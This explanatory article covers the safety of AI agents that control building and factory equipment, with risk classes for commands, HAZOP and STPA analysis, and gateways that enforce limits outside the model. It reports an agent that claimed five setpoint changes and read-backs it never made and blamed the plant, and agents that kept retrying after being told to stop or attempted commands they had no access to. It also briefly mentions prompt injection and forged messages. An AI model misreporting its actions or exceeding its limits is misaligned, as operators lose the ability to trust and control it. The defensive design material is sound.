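# Safety of AI agents that control devices in buildings and factories: permissions, fallback to local control, and human authority

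## How buildings and factories are controlled, and where AI agents fit

Large buildings and factories run mostly under automatic control. Computers hold rooms at a chosen temperature, lock and unlock doors, read electricity meters, move goods along conveyors and send mobile robots between stations. Engineers call these computers and their networks operational technology (OT), as distinct from office IT, because they monitor and control physical equipment. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies building automation, physical access control and industrial control systems as OT.

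Researchers and vendors are now connecting AI agents to OT. An agent here is software, built on an AI model, that chooses commands and issues them to devices, alone or with other agents. *Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation* (Henkel, Gehlhoff and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines an industrial agent as one that acts autonomously towards its design objectives, with a foundation model (a large model trained on broad data, such as a language model) central to how it interprets context, decides and acts. A chatbot that only answers questions about a building is not an agent under either definition, but it becomes one when it can write a value to a thermostat.

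### An illustrative site

From here on, the examples use an invented site, a six-storey office building with a workshop. Four air-handling units, the large machines that filter, heat or cool air and blow it through ducts, supply 120 zones. A zone is a room or group of rooms with its own controller. The building also has a server room that needs cooling day and night, 60 controlled doors, and 30 submeters that measure electricity use in different parts of the site. Its one supply meter has a remote disconnect, a switch that can cut power to the whole site over a network. Six mobile robots carry parts and parcels.

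| Layer | What it does | At the illustrative site |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors and actuators | Sensors measure; actuators move or switch something | Room thermometers, dampers, chilled-water valves, door locks |
| Local controller | A small computer beside the equipment that runs fixed control logic without the network | 120 zone controllers, and one controller on each air-handling unit |
| Building management system (BMS) | Software and controllers that monitor and command the building's equipment, with schedules, alarms and operator screens | One BMS for heating, cooling and ventilation |
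| Agent | Reads data and messages, then chooses and issues commands | Software that can write values through the BMS |

Factories have the same layers under other names. The local controller is usually a programmable logic controller (PLC), and in a chemical plant the supervisory layer is a distributed control system.

### From a request to a valve and back

Suppose someone in a third-floor meeting room at the illustrative site asks the agent for a cooler room on a warm afternoon. The agent looks up the zone and reads its temperature, 24.5 °C, and its cooling setpoint, 24 °C. A setpoint is a local controller's target value. The agent writes a new setpoint of 22.5 °C to the BMS, which sends it over the building network to the zone controller. Every few seconds, the zone controller subtracts the setpoint from the measured temperature. Because the difference is now two degrees, the controller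 opens the damper, a flap in the duct, to let in more cool air.

The open damper lowers the pressure in the duct, and the controller on the air-handling unit speeds up its fan. More air crosses the cooling coil and is slightly too warm when it leaves, so the same controller opens the chilled-water valve until the supply air returns to its target temperature. Cooler air reaches the meeting room, the thermometer reading falls, and the zone controller begins to close the damper again. The BMS receives the reading, and some minutes later the agent retrieves it and can tell the person that the room has reached 22.5 °C.

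The agent changed one number, the setpoint. If the agent had crashed immediately afterward, the room would still have cooled. But the change also had effects outside the room, because the fan and valve serve other zones too.

### Setpoints, actuators and control logic

A writable point is a single value on a device that a command can change. Sites have many of them. If each zone controller in the illustration exposes five, the zones alone have 600 writable points. The damage a bad value can do depends on which part of the control loop it alters.

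Changing a setpoint leaves the loop intact. Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, a survey of language models in control systems, describe the arrangement with a formula that in simplified form reads:

*u*(*t*) = κ(*x*(*t*); θ)

Here *x* is the measured state, such as the room temperature, κ is the fixed control law in the local controller, and *u* is its output to the actuator. The language model supplies only the parameters θ, such as a setpoint. The inner loop recomputes *u* continuously, while the model revises θ every few seconds or minutes. θ stays constant between revisions, and if a call to the model fails, the controller keeps using the last value. Du and Chan also consider the case where the model returns a θ that is wrong by some amount δ. If the control law responds smoothly to its parameters, the output shifts by at most *L* × |δ|, where *L* measures how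 sensitive the law is to them.

Du and Chan offer this as a design template, not a theorem, and they assume only that large errors are improbable. Ordinary software can set a firmer limit on errors. If it rejects every setpoint outside 20 to 26 °C, no error can exceed six degrees.

A direct command to an actuator bypasses the local controller, so the actuator no longer responds to the sensor. Technicians have good reasons to do this, such as testing a valve or flushing a pipe. But if an agent forces a valve fully open, the valve stays open even as the room drops to 18 °C, unless something else intervenes. The agent has taken over the local controller's job and may be too slow to do it. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC), puts the timescale of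 HVAC loops at seconds for fast dampers and several minutes for sequencing chillers. Agents that work in several steps add seconds to each decision. One chiller-control system in the review needed about two seconds per step, which is fast enough for chillers but too slow for the fastest loops.

Rewriting control logic changes κ itself, so Du and Chan's bound no longer applies. The new program treats every later reading differently, and the effect may not show until months later, for example on the first cold night. Agents already do this kind of work, though not directly on live equipment. According to Siemens' *How industrial AI is reshaping automation engineering*, the company's Eigen Engineering Agent writes PLC code, creates test routines and fixes compile errors, and engineers review the output. In November 2026 Siemens extended the agent to the control system it sells to chemical, pharmaceutical,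 and oil and gas plants. There the agent works in an engineering environment separate from the running plant, and engineers use existing test and approval procedures to decide which changes go into production.

Factory agents often issue another kind of command, a call to a "skill". In *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing*, Köhle, Anicic and colleagues (2026) gave agents skills such as moving a plate one step along a conveyor or inspecting a product. The machine's own program carries out the motion, so the agent leaves the fast control below it unchanged, as it does when it sends a setpoint. But a skill call still starts a movement, and in a real factory someone may be standing in its path.

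All of this is normal control, which keeps equipment doing its job. A safety function is a protection that works independently of normal control. For example, a boiler cut-out has its own temperature sensor and breaks the burner circuit when the water gets too hot, whatever the BMS commands. A robot's obstacle stop is likewise independent of the software that plans its route. This independence has to be physical or at least architectural. A high-temperature limit that exists only in the zone controller's program is useful, but anyone who can rewrite the program can remove it.

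Finding out which protections a site has can be hard. Siemens notes that tracing how a single interlock (a condition that blocks or forces an action) works can take hours of manual review if the plant's documentation is incomplete. Whoever sets an agent's limits should expect to do some of that tracing, because the limits depend on assumptions about what will stop the equipment if the agent makes a mistake.

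### What a language model adds

Buildings had automatic supervision long before language models. The simplest form is a schedule that turns cooling on at seven and off at six. In model predictive control (MPC), a mathematical model of the building predicts temperatures over the coming hours under different plans, and a solver picks the cheapest plan that keeps rooms within comfort limits. The controller applies the first step of that plan, takes new measurements and solves the problem again. In reinforcement learning (RL), a program learns its control policy by trial and error, usually in a simulator, using a score that rewards comfort and penalises energy use.

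These methods need clean numerical inputs and a goal written down in advance, whereas a language model can work from text. *Context-aware LLM-based AI Agents for Human-centered Energy Management Systems...* (He and Jazizadeh, 2025) gives the example of an occupant who complains that a room feels stuffy. A rule-based system has no rule for "stuffy", but a language-model agent can turn the complaint into changes to airflow and setpoint. It can also read manuals, alarm logs and work orders, and interpret the cryptic labels manufacturers give data points. Neubauer and colleagues regard those labels as a main reason advanced control has spread slowly, because engineers have to rebuild the data connections for every building.

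The other promising use for agents is handling unforeseen faults. Köhle and colleagues simulated a conveyor segment that reported success while moving nothing. A fixed program can handle such a fault only if its programmer anticipated it. The agents could compare the plate's expected position with its actual position, and some found a way around the blocked segment without any failure-handling code.

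The case for letting a language model run the control loop is much weaker. Neubauer and colleagues still recommend model predictive control (MPC), reinforcement learning (RL) or rules as the default for closed-loop control, with the language model explaining the controller's actions, interpreting what operators want and proposing slow adjustments. In the optimisation study they found most grounded in real operations, a language model saved 1.9% more energy than an expert policy in a simulation of a hospital's chillers, calibrated to the plant. They add that MPC and RL have also had few demonstrations in real buildings, so the evidence for them is thin too.

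AI agents can also be unreliable. In a test by He and Jazizadeh that used 120 requests and data from four homes, a prototype answered 86% of device-control requests correctly, 74% of those about scheduling and automation, and 49% of those about cost estimates. Newer models will do better, but a fixed schedule doesn't make this kind of error. Neubauer and colleagues also cite a workflow whose recommendations varied from run to run. An agent that reads text can also follow instructions in it that it should have ignored, a weakness known as prompt injection.

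### What "distributed" means

Control at the example site is distributed even without AI, because each of the 120 zone controllers runs its own loop. AI agents make it more distributed in two ways.

A building or factory may have several AI agents, and their commands can conflict. For example, one agent might answer comfort requests, another reduce the electricity bill and a third dispatch the robots. Köhle and colleagues compared three ways of dividing the work in a simulated factory with six modules around a conveyor: an orchestrator agent delegating to an agent for each module, module agents messaging each other directly, and a single agent controlling everything. Each arrangement attempted nine production tasks ten times. The single agent and the peer-to-peer group both averaged a 93% success rate. The orchestrator did less well overall, but it was the only one to overcome the silent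 conveyor fault in all ten runs, which the researchers attribute to its view of the whole factory. Splitting the work among agents did not generally improve success, but it can help contain mistakes, because an agent with access to one module can directly disturb only that module.

Some of the control may also sit off site. The HVAC studies rely heavily on commercial models that run in the provider's cloud, so if the internet connection fails, the site loses the agent while the local controllers keep working. Neubauer and colleagues also point out that providers can update these models without notice. An agent that passed its tests may therefore behave differently months later, even though nobody at the site has changed it.

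### Where deployment stands

Companies have begun to sell AI agents for building control. Honeywell Technologies, the automation business that remains after Honeywell's break-up, launched Forge Cognition in October 2026. The platform runs agents and digital twins (simulations kept in step with the real equipment) on top of existing building systems, and it has manual, semi-autonomous and autonomous modes. *AI platform for facility operations* (Climate Control News, 2026) reported that operators set the level of oversight and can override the platform at any time. The company has not yet enabled the autonomous mode. In *Honeywell Technologies launches a 'brain behind the building' with Nvidia and Dell* (Lichtenberg, 2026), its chief technology officer, Suresh Venkatarayalu, said that people would probably stay in the loop for the next two to three years, after which customers would decide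 when to switch. He also said, "I wouldn't deploy these agents without my control system in place."

The main pilot is at Voyager, a headquarters building of the chip maker Nvidia with roughly 750,000 square feet. The two companies gave themselves 90 days to show meaningful results, agreed on five performance targets and tracked about 900 pieces of equipment week by week. The agents broke down the utility bill by floor, zone and hour, and flagged heating that ran to a fixed threshold all year regardless of the weather. Venkatarayalu put the potential saving at close to 10%, but Lichtenberg makes clear that the companies have not achieved it. Other pilots are under way at a hotel in Dubai, a shopping mall in Singapore, Vanderbilt University and two of the company's own campuses.

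Other vendors describe more autonomy. Climate Control News' *Willow live in 47 countries* (2026) reported that Fortune 100 companies have live agents from the software company Willow in their building portfolios, and that these agents are capable of "supervised, autonomous action". For process plants, Honeywell (2026) introduced Experion Cognition, which makes recommendations and automated decisions in the control room. The launch followed a live proof of concept at the petrochemical company Borouge's Ruwais complex in Abu Dhabi, and Honeywell planned a commercial release for the third quarter of 2026. Its announcement reports that in several pilots the platform predicted alarm incidents an average of five to ten minutes ahead, but gives no figure for decisions the software carried out by itself. These accounts come from the sellers, and "supervised" can mean anything from a person approving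 every command to someone occasionally checking a log.

Factory agents appear mostly as planners and assistants. At its electronics plant in Erlangen, Siemens uses an agent to generate production scenarios when new orders arrive. A digital twin of the factory validates the proposals before anyone implements them, and human planners see the consequences of each option. Agents have also controlled real machinery on a small scale. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a proof of concept in which agents planned and ran processes on a physical modular production system. Henkel and colleagues reviewed 88 publications on industrial agents, found in a September 2025 search, and placed 75% at the stage between laboratory validation and demonstration. Only eight, or 9.1%, came close to operational use.

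The fullest independent assessment for buildings is by Neubauer and colleagues, who coded 66 peer-reviewed studies of language models in HVAC. They classed none as ready for use now, three as near-term and 63 as research-only. Four papers reached pilot level, covering three field deployments. Two of the three near-term papers report the same office trial, and the third describes a tool that extracts data from building documents and does not control equipment. Of the 15 studies on control and optimisation, 12 took place entirely in simulation.

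One reviewer did all the coding, so individual classifications could change. The review also stops at the end of March 2026 and leaves out preprints and vendors' own work, so it could not have included Forge Cognition. Most importantly, its largest group of studies used GPT-4 or GPT-4o. Models have advanced a lot since, so the findings on accuracy and faulty reasoning are dated. The finding on readiness is less dated, because "ready now" required sustained or repeated use in real buildings under human oversight, however good the model was. The later pilots may eventually provide evidence of such use, but their operators have so far published only targets, early results and potential savings.

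## Sorting commands by what they could do

Before deciding what an agent may change at a site, the operator needs a full list of what it could change. The BMS, the door system, the metering software and the robots' fleet manager can usually each export their writable points. The list should also show the commands for each point, because one point often accepts several. A fan's on/off point, for example, both starts and stops the fan, and stopping it by mistake may be much worse than starting it by mistake.

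At the illustrative site, the 600 zone points are 120 copies of the same five, so the facilities team can sort five sets of commands and then look for exceptions, such as the zone that contains the server room. A point whose purpose nobody can establish stays on the list, but the agent gets no access to it. The agent should also have no access to anything missing from the list, because agents do attempt commands that are not on it. *Narrow and Deep* (2026) describes a language-model agent that changed setpoints in a live industrial plant. Two of its commands named a setpoint that the plant did not expose for writing.

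### Five questions for each command

1. What is the worst credible result if the command is wrong?
2. How fast would the harm arrive, compared with how fast someone would notice?
3. Can anyone undo it?
4. How many people, rooms or sites does it reach?
5. Would an independent safety function stop it?

A result is credible if a wrong value sent at a bad moment is enough to cause it, given the actual condition of the equipment. A fire that requires four unrelated failures doesn't count, because every command on the site would then have the same worst result. Severity and reach should be assessed separately. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for evaluating how agents handle risk, gives the example of leaked credentials, which are equally sensitive whether they go to one person or a thousand. In a building, a temperature of 28 °C is a nuisance in one office but can force everyone to go home if it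 affects 120 zones.

People easily overestimate how quickly they would notice a fault. Ryan Keesbury, who manages the headquarters of an engineering firm in Illinois, describes an example without AI in FMJ's *Case Study*. A single damper would close without warning, and within seconds the unit that exhausted air from the firm's laboratories would shut down. The building's control system archived readings every five minutes, so its records missed the event. Staff went through 25 shutdowns and eight months of investigation before they had a solid lead, a fault in the damper's motor. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and eight other government agencies, warns that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them.

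The time available before a command also matters. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which sets criteria for how far to automate an action, compares the time available for a decision with the time a competent person needs to review it. If the available time is shorter, nobody can approve each action, so the operator must choose whether to automate it without that approval. In a building, a local controller is usually the best candidate for making such fast decisions.

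The same work ranks reversibility above its other criteria because an error that someone can undo is only a setback. But undoing a command may not undo its consequences. If an agent's change to a server-room setpoint makes the servers overheat, restoring the setpoint won't recover the work people lost. Human approval doesn't make an action reversible either, since *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats reversibility as a property of the action, whoever authorises it. Engineers can sometimes make an action reversible by design. In *Autonomous Edge-Deployed AI Agents for Electric Vehicle Charging Infrastructure Management* (2026), chargers keep two banks of firmware, so a failed update leaves a working version to go back to. The agent still needs a person's confirmation before it installs an update.

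The question about safety functions needs the most care. In Keesbury's building, a pressure switch worked as designed and stopped the exhaust before suction could crush the duct, but this also stopped the airflow that kept fumes away from the chemists. A safety function therefore counts only if it prevents the particular harm being assessed. The team should answer the first four questions as if no protection existed, and only then relax the result where a tested protection justifies it. The record will show which commands depend on which protection, so if technicians take a robot's obstacle stop out of service, the team knows which commands to withdraw.

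The agent's confidence does not affect how a command is sorted. In the charging design, an agent with a high enough confidence score can reset a communication protocol on its own, but it cannot switch high voltage or override thermal protection, however high its score.

### From answers to classes

The answers put each command into one of four command classes, which set how much freedom the agent has. The team works down this list and stops at the first class that fits:

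1. No access: the command could injure someone or cause lasting damage, and no independent safety function would prevent it; or the command alters a safety function or control logic.
2. Ask first: the command could cause serious loss or disruption, and a person has time to judge it. If there is no time, the agent gets no access.
3. Act and report: the effects are moderate and someone can reverse them within hours, but they reach beyond one zone or other people need to know about them.
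4. Act alone: the worst result is brief discomfort or a small cost in one zone.

A command goes in the stricter class if nobody can answer one of the questions about it, or if two people who know the equipment answer differently. The team writes down the missing fact and who could find it, so that they can reclassify the command once someone has run the test or traced the wiring.

The first class follows CISA's guidance that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT. It is also the default for unsorted commands. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a different default for software agents, under which the system blocks listed dangerous actions, allows listed safe ones and sends everything else to a person. In a building, that person would be approving commands to equipment nobody has analysed, and people who get too many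 requests approve them by reflex.

"Act and report" works only if the report comes from the BMS or another system that received the command, not from the agent. In one live run in *Narrow and Deep*, the agent issued no command for 3 hours and 10 minutes but reported five setpoint changes in that time, four of them with values it said it had read back. It twice noticed that the setpoint had not moved, and both times it attributed this to the plant.

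### Why the class belongs to the command

Sorting individual commands takes longer than sorting whole devices, but one device can accept both trivial and dangerous commands, and similar devices can do very different jobs. In a building management system (BMS), an office airflow setpoint and a laboratory exhaust setpoint may both be a number on the same model of controller. If the office value is wrong, the room gets stuffy. If a laboratory loses exhaust, the emergency team at NY Creates, a research organisation in New York State, is to consider stopping work at the fume hoods or evacuating the building, under its *Standard Operating Procedure for Lab Exhaust Reduction or Loss* (2025).

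Commands to the same meter or robot can also differ widely in risk. Reading the supply meter changes nothing, while opening its disconnect cuts power to the whole site. Sending a robot on an errand is acceptable because the robot slows down or stops when it detects an obstacle in the safety zones around it, but a command that edits those zones can remove that protection. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) makes a comparable point about banks, that a fully autonomous agent that can only read is a lower risk, judged by its actions alone, than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval.

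The table sorts twelve commands at the illustrative site. In these examples, a fan extracts welding fumes from the workshop, and air-handling unit 4 supplies the workshop with air.

| Command | Worst credible result | Speed and notice | Can anyone undo it? | Reach | Independent protection | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a submeter | Wrong figure in a report | Days; at the next check | Yes | One meter | None needed | Act alone |
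| Change one office's cooling setpoint within 20–26 °C | Discomfort | Minutes; occupants notice | Yes, in minutes | One zone | None needed | Act alone |
| Change an air-handling unit's supply-air temperature setpoint | Many warm or cold rooms | Under an hour; occupants complain | Yes, within hours | About 30 zones | None | Act and report |
| Send a robot with a parcel along an approved route | Collision with a person | Seconds; too fast to intervene | Not an injury | People on the route | Obstacle stop | Act and report |
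| Change the cooling setpoint in all 120 zones at once | Building unfit for work | Under an hour; everyone notices | Yes, but the day is lost | Whole building | None | Ask first |
| Raise the server-room cooling setpoint | Servers shut down and work is lost | Minutes if cooling then fails | Setpoint yes, lost work no | All server users | Servers' thermal cut-out, for hardware only | Ask first |
| Force a chilled-water valve open | Condensation damages ceilings | Hours; nobody notices overnight | Valve yes, damage no, except by repair | About 30 zones | None | Ask first |
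| Unlock the main entrance at night | Theft | Minutes; perhaps nobody until morning | Not the theft | Whole site | None | Ask first |
| Stop the workshop's fume extraction | Welders breathe fumes | Minutes; welders may not notice | Not the exposure | Workshop | None | No access |
| Rewrite an air-handling unit's control program | Equipment damage in rare conditions | Months; at the first frost | Program yes, damage no | About 30 zones | Uncertain | No access |
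| Edit a robot's safety zones | Robot fails to stop for a person | Seconds; at the next encounter | Not an injury | Anyone nearby | The command may disable it | No access |
| Open the supply meter's disconnect | Loss of power to lifts, servers and extraction | Immediate; everyone notices | Power yes, consequences no | Whole site | None for most effects | No access |

Later sections deal with locks and supply disconnection. Two other rows could reasonably have gone elsewhere.

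In the first example, an agent proposes raising a server room's setpoint from 22 to 25 °C to save electricity. Servers run well at 25 °C, the cooling still works, and anyone can reverse the change at once, all of which favour "act and report". But a warmer room leaves less time to respond if the cooling fails. Suppose the room would then warm by 0.5 °C a minute, the servers would shut down at 35 °C, and the duty technician would need 15 minutes to start the standby unit. The technician would have 26 minutes if the room started at 22 °C, 20 at 25 °C, and only 14 at 28 °C, so 25 °C would be acceptable and 28 °C would not. The warming rate is a guess until someone measures it with the room's present load, so the rule for doubtful cases puts the command in "ask first". If a test confirmed the rate, the team could move changes up to 25 °C to "act and report" and keep higher setpoints in "ask first".

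The robot errand is harder because the worst result is an injury. Without protection, the agent would get no access. The obstacle stop makes access acceptable because it acts in time, works independently of the agent, and can be tested by the team. Asking a person to approve every errand would add little, since the approver cannot see who will step into the corridor two minutes later. The robots also make dozens of trips a day, which is a reason to let the agent act alone. But staff need to know where the robots are, for example if one blocks a corridor, so a report is worth the small effort.

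The argument holds only for loads that fit within the robot's outline. A long pipe could stick out beyond the area the robot's sensors cover and hit someone before the robot stopped. The team should therefore split the command in two. The agent may dispatch parcels and report, but it has no access to trips with overhanging loads. A person starts and accompanies those trips.

### Finding dangers that a list misses

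A point list treats commands one at a time. Engineers have older methods for finding dangers that arise when commands interact, and two are particularly useful here.

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is a structured search for departures from what the designer intended. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) standard *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016) describes the procedure. A team of specialists divides the system into parts and states the design intent of each. The team then applies guide words such as "no", "more", "less", "reverse", "early" and "before" to each property of a part, and looks for the causes and consequences of every credible deviation.

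At the illustrative site, the supply-air temperature setpoint of an air-handling unit is meant to deliver air at 14 °C. "More" means air at 20 °C, so the zone dampers open fully and the fan runs at full speed, but the rooms still warm up. "Less" means air cold enough to make ducts drip. "No" means the command never arrives, although the agent treats it as delivered.

The order of commands can also matter, which the point list does not show. If the agent raises the chilled-water temperature before it raises the supply-air setpoint, the cooling coil may be unable to reach the old supply-air target. The valve then opens fully and can no longer control the temperature. The two setpoints should be sorted together, because sorting them separately could allow an agent to change one but not the other. A similar problem arose in *Narrow and Deep*, where the plant's safety layer refused 25 of the 61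 commands that reached it in live runs. Eleven of those refusals concerned a chilled-water setpoint that was off limits for the run. According to the knowledge the agent drew on, that setpoint should be adjusted together with the supply-air setpoint.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from the controller and its commands. The *STPA Handbook* (Nancy Leveson and John Thomas, 2018) defines an unsafe control action as a command that leads to a hazard in a particular context and a worst-case environment. A command can be unsafe in four ways: the controller fails to give it; the controller gives it when doing so is hazardous; it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order; or it stops too soon or lasts too long.

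Applied to "stop the supply fan of air-handling unit 4", which feeds the workshop, the four types give:

- Not given: the extraction has failed, the supply fan keeps blowing, and fumes spread from the workshop into the offices.
- Given: the agent stops the fan while the extraction is running. Air leaves the workshop faster than it enters, the pressure drops, and people struggle to open the doors.
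- Wrong order: at closing time the agent stops the supply fan before the extraction has shut down, with the same effect on the doors.
- Too long: the agent holds the fan off after the morning shift has started welding.

Running extraction while a supply fan is off can make doors hard to open. NY Creates tells its staff to reduce exhaust if a failed supply unit causes this problem, and the University of British Columbia's laboratory procedure *Ventilation (HVAC) Failure (Building Wide)* (2022) warns that doors may be difficult to open when ventilation fails. Yet each command looks harmless on a list, because stopping a supply fan at night is routine and starting the extraction protects whoever is welding. An energy agent could stop the fan and another agent could start the extraction at a late worker's request, without either doing anything unusual. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial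 Services* says more generally that several agents can together carry out an action that none of them could alone, and recommends testing the system as a whole.

The remedy is to forbid any agent to stop the fan while the extraction runs, or to start the extraction while the fan is off. The four classes cannot express this condition, so it needs a separate rule. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) apply STPA to agents that use software tools and attach their rules to sequences of actions. A blocklist forbids a sequence, an allowlist permits it, and a third tier requires confirmation. These correspond roughly to "no access", "act alone" and "ask first". The fourth tier, the "mustlist", requires one action to follow another, just as "act and report" requires a report to follow an action. An automated search of a formal model of their approach,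 with a calendar agent as the example, found violations without the rules and none with them. They had not yet built the software to enforce the rules on a running agent.

Both methods depend on the people who use them. Leveson and Thomas call their four types of unsafe command provably complete, but a team can still overlook a context, such as the late worker. HAZOP needs an accurate description of the design, which many old buildings lack. The full analysis is worth the effort for commands in the two stricter classes and for equipment that shares air, water or power, but it is unnecessary for an office lamp.

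### How the classes compare with research practice

Neubauer and colleagues sorted the HVAC studies in their review by a related scale with four responsibility levels:

| Responsibility level | What the language model does | Nearest command class |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory | Recommends; a person decides and acts | No access, though the agent may still advise |
| Generates, human reviews | Produces code, a report or parameters; a person checks them before use | Ask first |
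| Autonomous, low risk | Issues commands in low-stakes areas such as comfort setpoints | Act alone, or act and report |
| Autonomous, high risk | Issues safety-relevant commands without human oversight, such as an emergency boiler shutdown | None |

The levels describe the role of a whole system, while the classes apply to single commands. One agent at the illustrative site would work at the first three levels in a single afternoon by recommending a change to a control program, asking to raise the server-room setpoint, and adjusting settings in an office by itself. No class corresponds to the fourth level because no command is given that level under the sorting rule.

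None of the 66 studies gave a language model an unsupervised high-risk role. Four gave one an autonomous low-risk role, all in comfort or advisory settings, and none of those four included a formal safety analysis. Neubauer and colleagues interpret this pattern as well-founded restraint across the field. It also means that an operator who wanted to give a language model an unsupervised high-risk role would find no record in these studies of how language models perform in one.

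### Are fixed classes too rigid?

A command's risk depends on the season and on who is in the building. Lowering the top floor's heating setpoint to 8 °C for a weekend saves energy in April but may freeze a pipe in January. If the command's risk class is fixed, it has to be based on the January risk all year. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) raises the same objection for software agents. It argues that many actions are neither strictly safe nor inherently unsafe, and it sorts each one into execute, ask or refuse according to context. STPA supports this premise because it always judges a command in context.

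The risk of a command can change with conditions, so its class can depend on measurements. A heating command could be "act and report" when the outdoor temperature has stayed above 5 °C for a day and the building is closed, and "ask first" at all other times. The agent must not be able to write to the sensors or schedules that determine the class, and a missing or outdated reading should trigger the stricter class. Some readings are unreliable even when they are current. For example, a motion detector can report a room as empty while someone sits still at a desk.

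Each yes-or-no condition also doubles the number of cases to classify, so three conditions give eight cases for one command and 320 for forty commands. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* identifies the same trade-off between coarse classes, which block safe actions, and very fine ones, which become a maintenance burden. Most commands need only one class and no conditions. Conditions make sense where the stricter class would cause frequent, unnecessary requests and a reliable sensor can distinguish the cases.

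Some context never reaches a sensor, such as an email about a technician on a ladder along a robot's route. Unlike a fixed rule, a language model can read that email. But someone could write a false message to get a command approved, and as Doshi and colleagues argue, safeguards that rely on a model make failures rarer without ruling them out. A sensible compromise is to let the model move a command to a stricter class but never to a looser one. If it misreads the email, the usual result is a delayed parcel or an unnecessary question.

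## Enforcing limits outside the model

The command classes have no effect until something enforces them. The easiest method is to write them into the agent's prompt, for example "never set an office outside 20 to 26 °C". This makes a forbidden command less likely, but the agent is still connected to the BMS and can send one.

Models disregard clear instructions even when nobody is trying to mislead them. Vyas and Mercangöz (2025), in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, had models plan routes through a diagram and told them, after a failure, to avoid routes they had already tried. Most retries repeated an old route. Those models date from 2024, but Penkov, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors*, describe a similar lapse in a much newer agent that ran a laboratory coating machine. After the machine refused three uploads, the agent kept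 checking whether the machine had become available, although it had been told to stop. The uploads stayed blocked because the machine's control software enforced the block.

In a building, a command gateway can enforce these limits. This is ordinary software between agents and devices that checks each command and can refuse it. Neubauer and colleagues include hard-coded constraints outside the language model in the minimum package they recommend for any HVAC deployment, because such constraints hold no matter how the model fails. Some systems lack them. *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026) cites a published design in which a language model changes values on a spray-coating machine with no safety check between the two.

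The gateway protects the equipment only if commands cannot reach the equipment any other way. *Device Context Protocol* (Yang, 2026) proposes a design for small devices in which the device acts on any message it receives, on the assumption that the gateway has already approved it. At the illustrative site, therefore, only the gateway has the password for the BMS, and the network blocks direct connections from the agent's computer. The agent also cannot edit the file that contains the limits.

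### One command through the gateway

That file has an entry for every writable point the agent may use. The entry for the third-floor meeting room could look like this:

| Field | Cooling setpoint, third-floor meeting room |
|---|---|
| Type and unit | Number, °C |
| Range | 20 to 26 °C |
| Largest single change | 2 °C |
| Largest total change in an hour | 3 °C |
| Shortest wait between changes | 5 minutes |
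| Interlock | No changes while the fire alarm controls the ventilation |
| Read-back | Setpoint within 10 seconds, room temperature after 30 minutes |

In Yang's example, a model asked to "raise the temperature to 72" sends 72 to a device that expects Celsius. Suppose an American visitor asks for 72 degrees in the meeting room, where the setpoint is 24 °C. The visitor means Fahrenheit, so the request is for 22.2 °C, but the agent sends 72.

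The gateway first checks whether the command is on its list and rejects it if not. This setpoint is on the list, so the gateway next checks the type and unit. The value is a number, as it should be, so only the unit can reveal the mistake. If the agent has sent "72 °F", the gateway can convert it with fixed arithmetic. If the agent has sent 72 without a unit, the gateway rejects it. But a confused agent may well label the number "°C", and then the command passes.

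The range check stops the command because 72 is far above 26. The gateway should then refuse the command, not replace it with the nearest permitted value. Setting 26 °C would make the room warmer for someone who wanted it cooler, and the agent might report success.

A range check misses smaller unit errors. If the visitor asks for "four degrees cooler", again in Fahrenheit, the right change is 2.2 °C. An agent that subtracts four from 24 gets 20 °C, which is within the range. The limit of 2 °C on a single change catches this error, but an hourly limit is also needed to stop an agent from making the same change in several small steps. The air-handling plant in *Narrow and Deep* has limits on step size, hourly change and cumulative change, and a waiting time between changes. Its software also checks whether a person has recently written to the plant. Even with these limits, agents brought the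 controlled variable into its target band in 12 of 14 live runs.

When the gateway refuses a command, it should give the reason. An agent that learns 72 is outside the range of 20 to 26 °C can work out that it sent a Fahrenheit value and send 22.2 °C instead, a change of 1.8 °C that passes all the checks described so far. The gateway should also cap the number of attempts, because an agent that can retry forever may eventually find a value that is permitted but wrong.

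The next check, for interlocks, depends on the current state of the equipment, which the text of a command does not contain. Taukoor and colleagues built 15 pairs of cases to show why this matters. Both cases in a pair had the same command, such as setting a machine to 100 revolutions per minute, but a protective light beam was clear in one and interrupted in the other, so the right answers were opposite. Given only the command, none of four language models got more than one pair right, and adding the interlock rules did not help. When the researchers added the machine's readings as well, the models got 0, 4, 11 and 13 of the 15 pairs right.

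A short program that applied the rules to the readings got all 15 right, which was guaranteed because the same rules had defined the right answers. The test was small, the researchers wrote most of the rules, and nothing ran on a machine. Stronger models than the small ones tested would probably do better with the readings, but no model can reliably do better without them. The gateway should therefore read the state from the equipment instead of relying on the agent's account, and refuse the command if the reading is too old. A single accuracy figure can also mislead a buyer. One model denied every command and still scored 66%, because about two-thirds of the cases were unsafe.

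The dry run comes after the interlocks and predicts a command's effect without carrying it out. Yang's protocol has a separate message type for dry runs, and Yang recommends them before irreversible operations such as unlocking a door. A dry run is hardly worth doing for one office setpoint, but it could show how many zones would run short of cooling if an air-handling unit's supply temperature changed.

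The gateway then sends the value to the BMS. If the connection drops before a reply arrives, the gateway cannot determine whether the command took effect. The software that Penkov and colleagues used retries only read requests after such a failure, because repeating a command could, for example, toggle a valve twice. A command such as "set to 22.2 °C" is therefore better than "lower by 1.8 °C", because sending it twice does no harm.

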